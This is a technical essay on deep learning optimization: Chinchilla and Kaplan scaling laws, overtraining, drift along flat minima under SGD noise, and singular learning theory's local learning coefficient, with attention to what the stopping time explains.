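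Hoffmann and colleagues followed their own advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fit gives a size term of 0.081, a training term of 0.075 and a total loss of 1.97. Unlimited training would lower the total by about 4%, to 1.90. Getting 90% of that improvement would take about 540 times as many tokens.

The same reasoning gives Kaplan and colleagues' stopping point. Their exponents were 0.076 for model size and 0.76 for the number of training steps, so the training term should be a tenth of the size term. Their formula has no E, so the loss at convergence is just the size term, and a run should stop when its loss is 10% above that. They estimated that reaching a given loss this way takes 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less computing than training a smaller model almost to convergence.

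The two groups disagreed more about how to use a larger budget. With ten times the computing, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference mainly to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their counts while working with small models.

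Besiroglu and colleagues had to redo the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues because the original optimizer stopped before it found the best values. It stopped early because the program averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up. Together with some rounding, this made the formula fit the data poorly. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used about 20 and the other two methods in the same paper gave about the same. The reported uncertainty was far too small because the fits used to estimate it had hardly moved from their starting values. The published exponents did not minimize the fitting error, so minimizing that error can't explain them.

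Because α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. It does depend on the data, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of only 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text.

How much loss further training would remove depends on the formula as well. *Skaling* (2026) reports that simply adding the two terms generally predicts the loss of new runs less well than a coupled formula does. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, likewise found that addition left an error about three times larger than

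L = E + (x^q + y^q)^(1/q),

where x is the size term, y is the training term and q is about 3.7. At the compute optimum x and y are still nearly equal. But when they are equal, the part of the loss above E is about 1.2x, and unlimited training would lower it only to x. That is a reduction of about a sixth, compared with a half under the additive formula. The coupled fit also has a much lower E, so these are shares of different totals.

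### Training past the compute optimum

Developers now train most models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models (models that have only been pretrained) whose developers report both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

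The largest models tend to be closer to the compute optimum. In a table of open models compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B has 39 tokens per parameter, while Qwen2.5-72B has 248 and the 2025 model EXAONE 4.0 32B has 438. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the ratio depends on which parameters you count. Kimi K2 has 484 tokens per active parameter but 15.5 when all parameters are counted.

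Developers train for so long mainly because a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such long training is called overtraining because it is more than would be best if the budget covered only training. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), it becomes the best use of compute if the budget also has to cover generating many answers to each question.

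The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues shows how this affects the two terms for the three models below, which took broadly similar amounts of computing to train. Gopher was a predecessor of Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Training term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
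| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.173 | 0.032 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the runs behind the fit used at most 500 billion tokens and different data. If it is roughly right, a model like Llama 3 8B is much closer than Chinchilla to the lowest loss it could reach at its size, but its loss is still falling, and doubling the number of training tokens would lower it by about 0.007.

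Experiments on small models show directly that the loss keeps falling this far into training. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on up to 400 different tokens per parameter and repeated the data up to four times. They measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers to a large set of tasks. For a model with 134 million parameters, this score fell from 0.863 at 400 tokens per parameter to 0.851 at 800, 0.841 at 1,200 and 0.837 at 1,600. Each result came after a separate learning-rate decay, so decay alone does not explain the improvement. Loss on held-out text also kept falling through all four passes at every model size, so a rule based on held-out loss would not have stopped these runs either.

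The evidence for larger models comes from training runs that were shorter relative to model size. The run that Donaghy and colleagues recorded ended at about 250 tokens per parameter, while held-out loss was still falling.

Developers may also stop a training run because of a time limit. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. Such a limit does not depend on how flat the loss has become.

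### Why the stopping time belongs in the explanation

In least squares, after training for time t, weights along directions with curvature well above 1/t are close to their best values, while weights along directions with curvature well below 1/t have covered little of the distance. The change is gradual. The curvature for a weight that has covered 90% of the distance is 22 times the curvature for one that has covered 10%.

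With enough flat directions, the total loss can fall slowly for a very long time even though the error in each direction shrinks exponentially. Suppose direction i has curvature 1/i², and every weight starts at 0 and has a best value of 1. At t = 100, the fifth weight has reached 0.98, the tenth 0.63 and the hundredth 0.01, and the total loss is about 0.031. At t = 10,000, the hundredth weight has reached 0.63 and the loss is about 0.0031. Training 100 times longer therefore lowers the loss tenfold, which is a power law like B/D^β. At any moment, nearly all the remaining loss comes from directions in which training has not finished.

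Meterez and colleagues' estimates for their final checkpoints suggest that language models behave similarly, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the training term.

A version of the "rain" example shows what this means for explanations by value. Suppose a model stores a separate score for each phrase, every probability starts at 0.5, and "rain" follows each of three phrases 30% of the time. A phrase's share of the data multiplies both the slope and the curvature of its part of the loss. After small-step training for t = 100,000, the outputs are:

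| How often the phrase occurs | Probability given to "rain" | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.3 |

The fact that 0.3 minimizes the loss explains the output for the most common phrase and roughly explains the output for the next most common, but not for the rarest, whose output has barely moved from its starting value. All three outputs come from the same checkpoint, and you need to know the stopping time to tell which of them the optimum explains.

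Real networks share weights between phrases, so they can often handle a rare phrase by using what they learned from common ones. Adam also rescales the steps, which speeds up learning in some of the slow directions. Both effects change which outputs the network has finished learning by a given time, but the stopping time still matters.

The problem is more serious for explanations by location, because two runs with different starting weights can end up close together in the steep directions and still be far apart in the flat ones.

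A defender of explanation by optimum can reply that models learn the strongest regularities first, and that these are usually the ones people want to explain. This is a good reply for least squares. With s = 1, stopping at t = 5 leaves a weight 0.7% short of its best value, and stopping at t = 10 leaves it 0.005% short. The exact stopping time hardly matters as long as it is much greater than 1/s, so Sober's form of explanation applies across a wide range of stopping times.

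The reply is more limited than it may seem. A regularity is strong in this sense if the loss curves steeply in its direction, which has little to do with how much people care about it. For example, a fact that appears in only a few documents can matter a great deal to a user but hardly affect the average loss. The exact formulas also apply only to linear models, whereas a neural network may later replace the mechanism behind a regularity it learned early.

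Showing that an output has stopped changing doesn't show that it is near its optimum either. Between t = 10 and t = 20, a weight with s = 1 hardly moves because it is almost at its optimum. A weight with s = 0.0001 also hardly moves, but because it learns so slowly, going from 0.1% to 0.2% of the distance. To tell these cases apart, we need an independent estimate of the best value, such as how often "rain" follows the phrase in the training data.

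## Drift along flat directions after the loss has levelled off

The weights can also keep moving after the loss has levelled off. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a network with 819,557 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Every run reached a training error of 0.000 by epoch 100, but the weights moved a large distance over the next hundred epochs. Even copies of one partly trained network ended up far apart when they were trained on the same data in different orders.

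Lipton concluded that the weights were moving through flat regions and had not reached a stationary point. His evidence for flatness is incomplete because a classifier with zero error can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. He also used weight decay, which can move the weights even where the loss on the data is flat. He noted that a network less oversized for its data might converge.

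### Why minima form connected sets

Suppose a network with D weights and one output fits n training examples exactly. Zero loss then imposes n equations on the D weights. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so the solutions form a set of dimension D − n. The two-weight example has D = 2 and n = 1, which gives the curve xy = 1. A network with a million weights that fits 50,000 examples would have a 950,000-dimensional set of minima.

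This count holds if the gradients of the n outputs are linearly independent at every solution (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021, *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*). The set of solutions may consist of several separate pieces, although Li, Wang and Arora cite experiments in which simple paths connected the minima of neural networks.

The count does not apply to a language model, because the same phrase has different continuations in the training data and no weights can fit them all. The model can still have exactly flat directions, where a change in one layer cancels a change in another, and many more nearly flat ones.

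### How noise pushes the weights along a valley

When a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so minibatch sampling alone doesn't move the weights along a set of minima. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that ordinary minibatch training stays at such a minimum, even a poor one, if it starts there. The theory therefore mostly concerns label noise, in which training adds a fresh random number to the label at every step.

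In the two-weight example, let the label be 1 + ε, where ε is σ or −σ with equal probability. One step then gives

x_next = x − η(xy − 1 − ε)y

y_next = y − η(xy − 1 − ε)x.

Squaring both and subtracting shows that each step multiplies x² − y² by

1 − η²(xy − 1 − ε)².

When xy is close to 1, the factor is about 1 − η²σ² whether ε is positive or negative, so x² − y² shrinks steadily even though the noise averages to zero. The weights therefore move along the curve toward (1, 1), where the sharpness x² + y² is lowest.

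This movement is far slower than the movement across the valley. For a run near (2, ½) with σ = 0.5:

| Learning rate | Steps to halve an error in the output | Steps to halve x² − y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 27,000 |
| 0.001 | 163 | 2.8 million |

Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes the first process ten times slower and the second a hundred times slower. At the higher rate, the sharpness falls from 4.25 to about 2.05 in roughly 80,000 steps. Meanwhile, the output fluctuates around 1, and the average loss on the true label stays below 0.003.

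The drift has the same general mechanism as self-stabilization, in which swings across a valley push the weights toward its wider end. Here noise produces the swings. Their variance is proportional to η, and so is the average slope toward the wider end. Each step moves the weights by η times the slope, so their average movement along the valley is proportional to η² per step. Nothing pushes them back, so over about 1/η² steps they travel a distance that does not depend on η.

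Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, worked out which minima are stable under label noise. Their criterion uses the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. A zero-error setting of the weights is stable only if no nearby zero-error setting has a lower average. In the two-weight example, the output xy has gradient (y, x), so the squared length is x² + y².

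Their analysis is local and covers too few steps for the weights to move far. Damian and colleagues extended it by showing that, under certain conditions, a run that starts near a minimum of the loss gets close to a stationary point of

L + (ησ²/B)R,

where B is the batch size. For small η, R is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At larger learning rates R penalizes high curvatures more, by an extra 39% for a curvature halfway to the 2/η limit. The theorem guarantees that the run gets close at some step, but not that it stays there.

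Li and colleagues described the whole path over about 1/η² steps, for any kind of noise, in the limit of a very small learning rate η. They applied the result to a model with d inputs, only k of which affect the target. With label noise, the number of examples needed grows as k log d, whereas gradient descent without noise needs a number proportional to d if it starts from large weights.

### How far trained networks move

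Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, measured the movement without adding label noise. They continued training five image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, running 10 more epochs with the settings from the end of the original training. Performance had levelled off, but the steps stayed nearly constant in length, and the squared distance from the starting point grew roughly as a power of the number of steps k, k^c.

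An ordinary random walk has c = 1. In further runs with ResNet-18, one of the networks, the exponent depended on the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Higher learning rates gave lower exponents because the weights overshot more and successive steps partly cancelled. The power law is only approximate, since the exponent rose when Kunin and colleagues fitted it to a longer stretch of training.

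The growing distance does not by itself show a drift toward flatter minima. Kunin and colleagues model the loss as a quadratic valley around one minimum, with noise in each direction proportional to the curvature there. Steep directions have stronger noise but also a stronger pull back toward the minimum. The two effects cancel, so the weights eventually spread equally far in every direction that curves. In the ResNet-18, the weights did spread about equally far along the steepest and thirtieth-steepest directions, although the curvatures of the two differed by a factor of six.

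Flatter directions take longer to reach this spread. At the learning rate and momentum of the ResNets, ten epochs are too few for directions with curvature well below 0.02. The weights could therefore keep moving away from their starting point while only spreading out around a single minimum, as their distribution approaches an invariant measure. The quadratic model also has the same curvature everywhere, so it leaves out the effect that pushes weights toward flatter parts of a valley.

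### Rotation under weight decay

In layers followed by normalization, the loss on the data is exactly flat in the direction that only lengthens the weights. As described earlier, gradient steps and weight decay balance when ‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2c/η), where c is the weight-decay coefficient. The weights keep turning after their length has settled, because each gradient step is at right angles to them. A step of length η‖g‖ turns them by about η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηc) radians. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree per step. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) names this state and extends the analysis to AdamW and other optimizers.

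Training can replace the weights almost completely while their length stays constant. Weight decay multiplies what is left of the old weights by 1 − ηc at every step. In the same example, only 37% of the original contribution remains after 100,000 steps, and the rest comes from later gradients. Defazio trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with these settings. Its layers started with different ratios of gradient to weight but quickly settled near the predicted value of 0.045.

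The weights can move more slowly even as this balance makes gradient norms grow late in training, because cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the angle that the weights turn through at each step. The balance does not explain all of the growth. When Defazio corrected the weight decay in a ResNet-50, the late jump disappeared, but gradient norms still rose slowly throughout training.

The balance may also be unstable. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) solves a regression model with normalization, a constant learning rate and constant weight decay. At the balance point, the weights alternate between two directions on either side of the best one, and small disturbances grow. Near the best direction the gradient is small, so weight decay shortens the weights. Shorter weights turn farther at each step and eventually overshoot. Gradients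 are larger away from the best direction, and they lengthen the weights again.

The solved model has no minibatch noise. In Defazio's run, noise kept the gradients from vanishing, which may be why the ratios stayed near the predicted value. In either case, the balance determines how fast the weights turn but not whether the turning changes what the network computes.

### Flatter minima or steadier gradients

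The results on label noise suggest that noise moves weights toward lower total curvature, meaning the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that this is a special case. They start from earlier work showing that minibatch training with small steps approximately minimizes

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the minibatch gradient).

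L is constant on a connected set of minima, so the second term determines where the weights move. The full gradient is zero at a minimum, so this term measures only how much the minibatch gradients fluctuate. If the network has a single output with constant label noise, the fluctuation is proportional to the total curvature, so both are lowest at the same point. With several outputs, they can be lowest at different points.

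Consider a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose task is to copy each input to the matching output. The inputs are independent with variance 1. The label noise has standard deviation 1 for the first output and 0.1 for the second. The table compares two minima that compute exactly the same function, with fluctuation measured for batches of one example:

| Minimum | First path (weight in, weight out) | Second path (weight in, weight out) | Total curvature | Gradient fluctuation |
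|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 8 | 4.04 |
| Least fluctuation | 1.19, 0.84 | 0.38, 2.67 | 18.7 | 3.13 |

Each hidden unit is connected to both outputs, although two of these connections have weight zero, so a highly active hidden unit amplifies the noise from both outputs. A large weight from a hidden unit to the quiet output amplifies only that output's noise. The fluctuation is lowest when the second unit has low activity and a large outgoing weight, which makes the minimum sharper. If one output is 100 times as noisy as the other, this minimum has a total curvature of about 146, while the flattest minimum still has 8.

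Xu and colleagues solved this problem for linear networks of any depth. In their experiments, nonlinear networks, including transformers, also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. When they switched a linear network from minibatches to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that sampling noise caused it. The theory does not describe the path to the final point. It also covers only small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large steps might suppress the sharpening.

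They also suggest that uneven noise could explain sharpening in language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others. This is less convincing. Under cross-entropy, gradient fluctuation equals total curvature when all of the model's probabilities match the data, so minimizing one minimizes the other. In the "rain" example, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is p minus the label, where the label is 1 if "rain" follows and 0 otherwise. If p = q = 0.3, the variance of this slope is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the curvature p(1 − p) is also 0.21.

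Xu and colleagues found sharpening with cross-entropy, but they compared networks trained on uneven noise with networks trained on even noise. That comparison doesn't show that the networks trained on uneven noise had flatter minima available for the same data.

The equality also fits the findings of Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They proved that minibatch noise favours flatter minima in language models that have reached the lowest possible loss. On simplified datasets, models with the same loss performed differently on later tasks, and the flattest did best. They produced some of these differences by continuing to pretrain after the loss had converged. Real language models have not reached the lowest possible loss, and their probabilities for rare phrases can be far off, so the two measures may still differ for them.

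In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) defend the link between noise and flatness with a different measure of curvature. They divide the Hessian by the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the network's predictions. The result is meant to be the same for any two weight settings that compute the same function. In small image classifiers, this measure tracked performance on new data better than ordinary curvature did.

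Their theorem about noise does not apply to drift along connected minima. It assumes that barriers separate the minima, which is false when the minima are connected, and that every direction affects the predictions, which is false when moving in some direction leaves the function unchanged. A measure with the same value everywhere on the curve xy = 1 also couldn't explain why label noise moves the weights to one part of it.

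### What the drift changes

Some drift changes only the weights, as when the weights before a normalization layer grow longer.

Other drift changes the network's internal representations (the activities of its hidden units). In the flattest version of the copying network, the first hidden unit carries the first input and the second unit carries the second. Suppose the two units instead carry the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by √2. The outgoing weights can undo this mixing, so the network still copies every input. Total curvature and gradient fluctuation are also unchanged, so neither account of the drift predicts which version training will produce.

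If a researcher labels the first unit "the detector for the first input", the label is right for a checkpoint with the first arrangement but wrong for one with the second, even though the two behave identically. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) studies this kind of drift and cites work on a similar phenomenon in the visual cortex of mice. Networks with nonlinear units have less freedom to drift this way, because mixing their units usually changes the output.

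Drift can also change predictions on new inputs while the training outputs stay fixed. Blanc and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements remained large without noise but fell to zero with it, though much later, on a time scale of 1/η².

In another of their experiments, a small network fitted a curve through a few points. After the training loss was already close to zero, label noise began to straighten the curve, which changed the predictions between the training points. The curve's final length was about 4.3, compared with 5.2 in a run without noise. Grokking is a more dramatic late change, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

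When a language model is pretrained on each text only once, a level training loss also means that the average loss on new text from the same source is roughly level. The model's individual predictions can still change, as can its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text and its response to fine-tuning.

If two checkpoints have the same loss, the loss cannot explain any difference between them, such as a difference in the length of the weight vector, in the role of a particular hidden unit or, where the training data leave several answers open, in the prediction on a new input. The loss can still explain the outputs on training examples that both checkpoints get right, because the data determine those outputs.

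Some of these features can be explained by an optimum of a different objective, as with the maximum-margin direction. Under label noise, that objective is the loss plus the curvature penalty. It can explain why a network ended at (1, 1) and not at (2, ½), provided training continued for about 1/η² steps after the loss levelled off. The penalty depends on the noise, the learning rate and the batch size, so the explanation has to include them. In the copying network, the two arrangements of hidden units have the same penalty as well as the same loss, so explaining which one a checkpoint has requires the history of the run.

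## Explanations by the degeneracy of minima

Explanations by degeneracy are meant to depend only on the volume of parameter settings that are nearly equally good, and not on the noise, the learning rate or the history of the run. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, makes this idea precise and includes a proof of a version of it for Bayesian learners.

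### Measuring degeneracy

Take a minimum w\* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. Watanabe showed that, for a broad class of models that includes neural networks, this volume shrinks as a power of ε when ε becomes very small:

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The lower it is, the more slowly the volume shrinks and the more degenerate the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of precision in the weights that it takes to halve an already small excess loss.

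For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^½ and λ is ½. For the loss w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of such terms, one for each weight, λ is the sum of their contributions. A minimum with d weights that curves in every direction therefore has λ = d/2, and each weight that becomes free lowers λ by ½. In the earlier example of a network with spare units, suppose the solution that uses all the units fixes 100 weights, while the solution that switches off half the units fixes 60 and leaves 40 free. Then λ is 50 for the first solution and 30 for the second.

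The two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)² shows how λ differs from sharpness. Near a point on the curve xy = 1 with sharpness S, the loss is about ½Sr², where r is the distance from the curve. The settings within ε form a strip that extends √(2ε/S) to either side:

| Point | Sharpness | Half-width at ε = 0.01 | Half-width at ε = 0.0025 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | ½ |
| (4, ¼) | 16.06 | 0.035 | 0.018 | ½ |

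Sharpness determines how wide the strip is, and λ determines how fast it narrows as ε decreases. Cutting ε to a quarter halves the width at both points, so λ is ½ everywhere on the curve. A constant λ cannot explain why label noise moves the weights toward (1, 1).

### How a Bayesian learner weighs loss against degeneracy

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over weights, called the prior. After seeing n examples, it multiplies the probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new distribution is called the posterior. For this to be a Bayesian update, the loss must be a negative log probability, as cross-entropy is.

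Within one region, a setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the region's minimum gets very little probability. The settings that count are those within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at its minimum. The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy,

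F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the posterior concentrates on the region where F is lowest.

Suppose one region has a minimum loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, while another has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10.

| Examples n | F for loss 0.10, λ = 20 | F for loss 0.11, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 238 | 179 |
| 9,118 | 1,094 | 1,094 |
| 20,000 | 2,198 | 2,299 |

With few examples, the more degenerate region is more probable, despite its higher loss. The order reverses abruptly near n = 9,100. At 8,000 examples the more degenerate region is about 19,000 times as probable as the other, but at 10,000 the other is about 2,700 times as probable. Singular learning theory treats such a switch as a phase transition.

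When two regions have the same loss, their relative probability depends only on λ. In the example with spare units, after 1,000 examples, the solution with λ = 30 is 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ times as probable as the one with λ = 50. Proponents of the theory also use λ to explain good performance on new data. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) summarises the argument that the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate solutions, and that these have the lowest expected error for a Bayesian learner with a large dataset.

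This is a good equilibrium explanation in Sober's sense. The posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on a path through parameter space. Once n is large enough, an advantage in λ also does not depend on the exact widths of the regions. On the curve xy = 1, by contrast, the flattest point has only 2.8 times the posterior density of (4, ¼) under a uniform prior, and more data do not increase that ratio.

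### Four assumptions

The free-energy formula is a mathematical theorem, but ordinary training departs from each of the following assumptions.

- The learner samples from the posterior. Developers use gradient descent, because exact Bayesian inference is far too expensive. In 2020 *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* listed the relation between the two as an open problem. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues for using the theory in AI safety, still grants that most of its results are Bayesian and that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights.
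- The weights are at a local minimum. Language-model checkpoints have directions of negative curvature, so they are not at one.
- The number of examples is very large for a model of fixed size. In practice, developers who have more data often train larger models, and a compute-optimal run uses only about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the terms that the formula leaves out can matter. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ log n + ½ log h to the free energy, apart from a constant, and the formula keeps only the first part. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, ½ log n is 14. If the curvatures of two directions differ by a factor of a million, the omitted parts differ by 7.
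- The tolerated excess loss ε goes to zero. In this limit only exact degeneracy lowers λ, and a direction with a curvature of one billionth counts as much as a steep one. Training stops much earlier, in Chinchilla's case an estimated 0.075 above the lowest loss for its size.

Researchers have proposed changes to address the last three, but none of these changes makes gradient descent equivalent to Bayesian sampling. A claim that the two are equivalent needs separate evidence.

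### Estimating λ at a real checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the loss at randomly disturbed weights instead. Starting from a checkpoint w\*, they take many small minibatch gradient steps, add random noise to each, and pull the weights gently back toward w\*. This procedure approximately samples from a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. The estimate is

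λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at w\*).

The factor β, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/log n, flattens the posterior so that the samples spread out further.

The formula works because the weights spread out more in flat directions. If the loss is hw² in some direction and the pull is weak, the samples there have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), whatever h is. Multiplying this by nβ gives ½, which is the correct value of λ. If the loss is hw⁴, the same calculation gives ¼, which is also correct.

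Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and for which λ is known exactly. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million weights, even when stochastic gradient descent had found the minimum. Like sharpness, the estimate depends on the training settings. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true λ for that network, so its estimates are meaningful only as comparisons between runs.

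The pull toward w\* changes what the estimator measures. If its strength is γ, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × h/(h + c), with c = γ/(nβ),

instead of ½. This is half the fraction of the distance that ridge regression covers with penalty c. A direction with curvature far below c hardly counts at all, although it would add a full ½ to the exact λ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give settings for one of their models that correspond to c = 1. Directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 then contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005. In practice, the estimate is close to half the number of directions that are steep compared with c.

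Away from a minimum, the estimate also reflects how much the loss could still fall nearby. The random steps drift downhill, which lowers the average loss and therefore λ̂. For example, if the checkpoint is 0.1 from the bottom in a direction with curvature 1, its loss could fall by 0.005 in that direction. With the same settings, the drift subtracts 0.25, which cancels the direction's whole contribution. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the checkpoint is degenerate or that training has not finished in many directions.

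Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates were stable throughout training if the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. With a weak pull, the weights could move away to settings with lower loss. They call it an open problem why the method works away from minima, and suggest that it may measure λ for some other function that has a stationary point at the checkpoint. Nobody has identified such a function. Until someone does, stable estimates show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it measures the λ in Watanabe's theorem.

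### Degeneracy at a chosen scale

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) want a measure of degeneracy that helps researchers work out what a network's parts do. They object to taking the limit ε → 0 because a trained network's computation includes some noise, and parameter settings that differ only in that noise should count as equivalent. They therefore define λ separately for each ε, as the rate at which log V changes with log ε.

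One of their examples is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The quadratic term dominates when w is well below c, and the quartic term when w is well above it, so the change happens where the loss is around c⁴. (The paper puts it near c^¼, which appears to be a slip.) For c = 0.1:

| ε | λ(ε) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.0002 | 0.33 |
| 0.000001 | 0.495 |

The same weight looks highly degenerate when the tolerated excess loss is 0.01 but not degenerate at all when it is one millionth. The posterior after n examples mostly covers losses within about 1/n of the minimum, so these tolerances correspond to about a hundred and a million examples, respectively.

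A finite ε suits networks whose training has stopped early, but Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to choose it. They suggest that ε might be about as large as the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts. An explanation that cites λ(ε) has to specify ε, because which of two regions is more degenerate can depend on its value.

### Comparing a network with its own outputs

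Bushnaq and colleagues deal with the missing minimum by changing the loss. For a checkpoint w\*, they define the behavioural loss of any other setting w as the average over the training inputs x of

‖f(x; w) − f(x; w\*)‖²,

where f(x; w) is the network's output. This is zero at w\* and can't be negative, so the checkpoint is always at a minimum. The change also solves a separate problem. Two networks can have the same average loss because one is better at some inputs and the other at others, and the ordinary λ can count them as equivalent. The behavioural loss is zero only if a network gives the same output as the checkpoint on every training input.

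Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice the resulting λ at a chosen ε. They expect a description of the network without redundancy to need that many numbers. Redundancy arises, for example, when the activities of several units in a layer are linearly dependent, so that the outgoing weights can change in ways that cancel out.

The behavioural loss can describe a network at any moment because every network is at a minimum of its own behavioural loss, even one with random weights. Being at that minimum therefore explains nothing about training. In the earlier run on the two-weight loss, the starting point (2, 1) minimizes the behavioural loss (xy − 2)², and the checkpoint after two steps, which has an output of 1.30, minimizes (xy − 1.3)². Both have λ = ½, as would a checkpoint with an output of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody trains with this loss.

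The measure could still be part of an explanation. If many weight settings compute almost the same function as the checkpoint, a search that chose weights in proportion to volume would be likely to find that function. If gradient descent resembles such a search, the volume of equivalent settings would help explain why training found that function. The explanation would also need the volume itself, but λ gives only the rate at which the volume shrinks.

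### Gradient descent compared with the posterior

In a quadratic valley, the posterior's variance in a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/h, so the posterior is ten times as wide in a direction where h is 1 as in one where h is 100. Kunin and colleagues' model of stochastic gradient descent gives an equal spread in both directions, so the two distributions differ even in this simple case.

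They can differ more at degenerate minima. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports experiments with one or two weights, in which the model learns a linear relation from noisy data. The posterior eventually concentrates on the most degenerate minimum in every case. The results for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) were mixed:

| Loss | What SGD did |
|---|---|
| One weight: an ordinary quadratic minimum and a degenerate one | With a large enough learning rate, runs escaped to the degenerate minimum |
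| One weight: two degenerate minima, one more so | Runs that started near the less degenerate one stayed there |
| Two weights: a line of minima, quadratic across it, with a more degenerate point on it | Runs zigzagged along the line to that point |
| Two weights: a similar line, but flatter than quadratic across it | Runs stopped at various places on the line |

The gradient for one example is its prediction error multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the weights. The average error is zero on a line of minima, but single examples still have errors because the data are noisy. If the output changes in proportion to the distance from the line, its slope on the line is not zero, so noise keeps pushing the weights off the line and they can move along it. If the output changes with the square of the distance, its slope on the line is zero, so the noise vanishes along with the gradient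 and the weights stop moving.

A Bayesian learner therefore favors degenerate points because of the volume around them, while gradient descent gets stuck near them because its steps become tiny. In the last experiment, the runs did not reach the most degenerate point even though no barrier separated them from it. These experiments refute the general claim that gradient descent ends where the posterior is concentrated, but they do not show how often large networks get stuck, since large networks have far more directions in which to move.

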